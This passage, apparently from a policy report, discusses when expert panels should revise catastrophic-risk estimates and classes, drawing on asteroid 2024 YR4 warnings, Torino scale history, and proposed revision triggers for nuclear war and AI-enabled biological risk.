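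A threat whose estimate is close to a boundary can also switch back and forth between classes. When three monitoring systems first assessed 2024 YR4, their probabilities differed by less than 20%, yet two of the systems put it at level 1 and NASA's put it at level 0. Suppose a panel's successive estimates for a threat are 0.9%, 1.1%, 0.95%, 1.05% and 0.9%. With a single boundary at 1%, the threat changes class four times. If it moves up at 1% but moves down only below 0.5%, it changes class once. The drawback of using two boundaries is that two threats with the same estimate may be in different classes because one of them previously had a higher estimate.

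Waiting for confirmation is another way to prevent flickering. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies the United Nations when an asteroid larger than about ten metres has more than a 1% chance of impact, and it must send another notice when the chance falls below 1%. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) explains that the estimate for 2024 YR4 was below the threshold by 21 February, but the network kept monitoring to confirm the fall. It closed the case on 24 February.

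A new definition can change a class without any new data. When IARC abolished Group 4, the one agent in it had to move to another group, whether or not anyone had studied it again. A panel that changes a definition should therefore ask its experts both the old question and the new one at least once. For example, a panel might first put the chance of a nuclear war that kills ten million people at 3%, and two years later put the chance of one that kills one million at 5%. If its experts now answer the old question with 3.5%, new evidence accounts for half a percentage point of the rise and the wider definition for the other 1.5 points. Changing the experts can also shift the estimate, so some of them should take part in both rounds.

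The panel should publish a log of every change, with the date, the old and new estimates, the reason, and whether the evidence, the definition or the panel's membership had changed. Readers could use the log to check for drift, such as nine out of ten revisions going in the same direction.

### One trigger for each threat

For nuclear war, confirmation that a recent false warning of attack reached a head of state could trigger a revision. In the earlier example with two possible yearly rates, the average risk after eighty quiet years is about 0.44% a year. If, as guessed before, such alarms are four times as common at the higher rate, one alarm would raise the average to about 1%. The panel should publish this guess before any alarm occurs, when nobody has a reason to adjust it. Governments may hide an alarm for decades, which makes this trigger less reliable, so a year without news of one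 should lower the estimate only slightly.

For malicious AI, the panel could use a repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models as a trigger for revising its estimates. Parry and colleagues have already asked forecasters how the results would change theirs. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A success rate of 50% would raise it to 1.3%. Their median prediction for novices with AI was only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so a result of 25% would be a surprise, and the panel should respond by asking for new estimates. It would need other triggers for cyberattacks and loss of control, which a laboratory trial does not measure.

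Neither trigger would move its threat out of the Lancet Commission's top layer, because the commission assigns threats to that layer by the worst harm they could do. Classes therefore need separate triggers from estimates, based on evidence about severity. To move nuclear war down, the commission would need evidence such as a convincing finding that smoke from burning cities could not cause a worldwide famine.

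### The cost to credibility

Frequent revision can make assessors look unreliable. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) describes five years of controversial asteroid warnings under the original Torino scale. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, complained that the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day. In response, astronomers reworded the scale, and the descriptions of several levels now include the forecast that new observations will probably lower the asteroid's rating to 0.

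The astronomer Brian Marsden thought rewording was not enough. He proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an object by the time left until the possible impact, and ignoring the object if the result was below 0.01. His rule would have kept 2024 YR4 out of the news for about four weeks. But when the asteroid reached level 3 on 27 January 2025, astronomers had tracked it for 31 days and the possible impact was 2,886 days away. The result was 0.011, just above the cutoff, so the public would still have seen the most dramatic part of the rise and fall.

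In 2025 the agencies explained the changes as they happened. NASA's specialist Davide Farnocchia had calculated in January that there was a 70% chance the estimate would pass 1%, which gave officials time to prepare. Journalists kept asking why the number changed, and one newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to include countries not on the original. Borzych, who was writing for NASA and may have been generous, nevertheless found that most coverage was accurate. Still, the episode suggests that people tolerate a changing estimate better when someone has told them to expect it.

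Assessors of nuclear war and AI have a harder task because they cannot promise an answer within weeks, but they can announce when they will publish and what would make them change an estimate sooner. Revising an estimate once a year, and otherwise only after a named trigger, would probably damage trust less than making small changes every month. However, readers who discover that a 2026 assessment relies on forecasts from 2022 may reasonably doubt the rest of it.

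Governments can also avoid tying every budget to the latest estimate by building capabilities that would help in many crises, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. In their pilot, coordination within government and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one, so the ranking is tentative. If a fuller study confirms it, ministries could fund both first and use later estimates to decide on measures that are expensive or hard to reverse.
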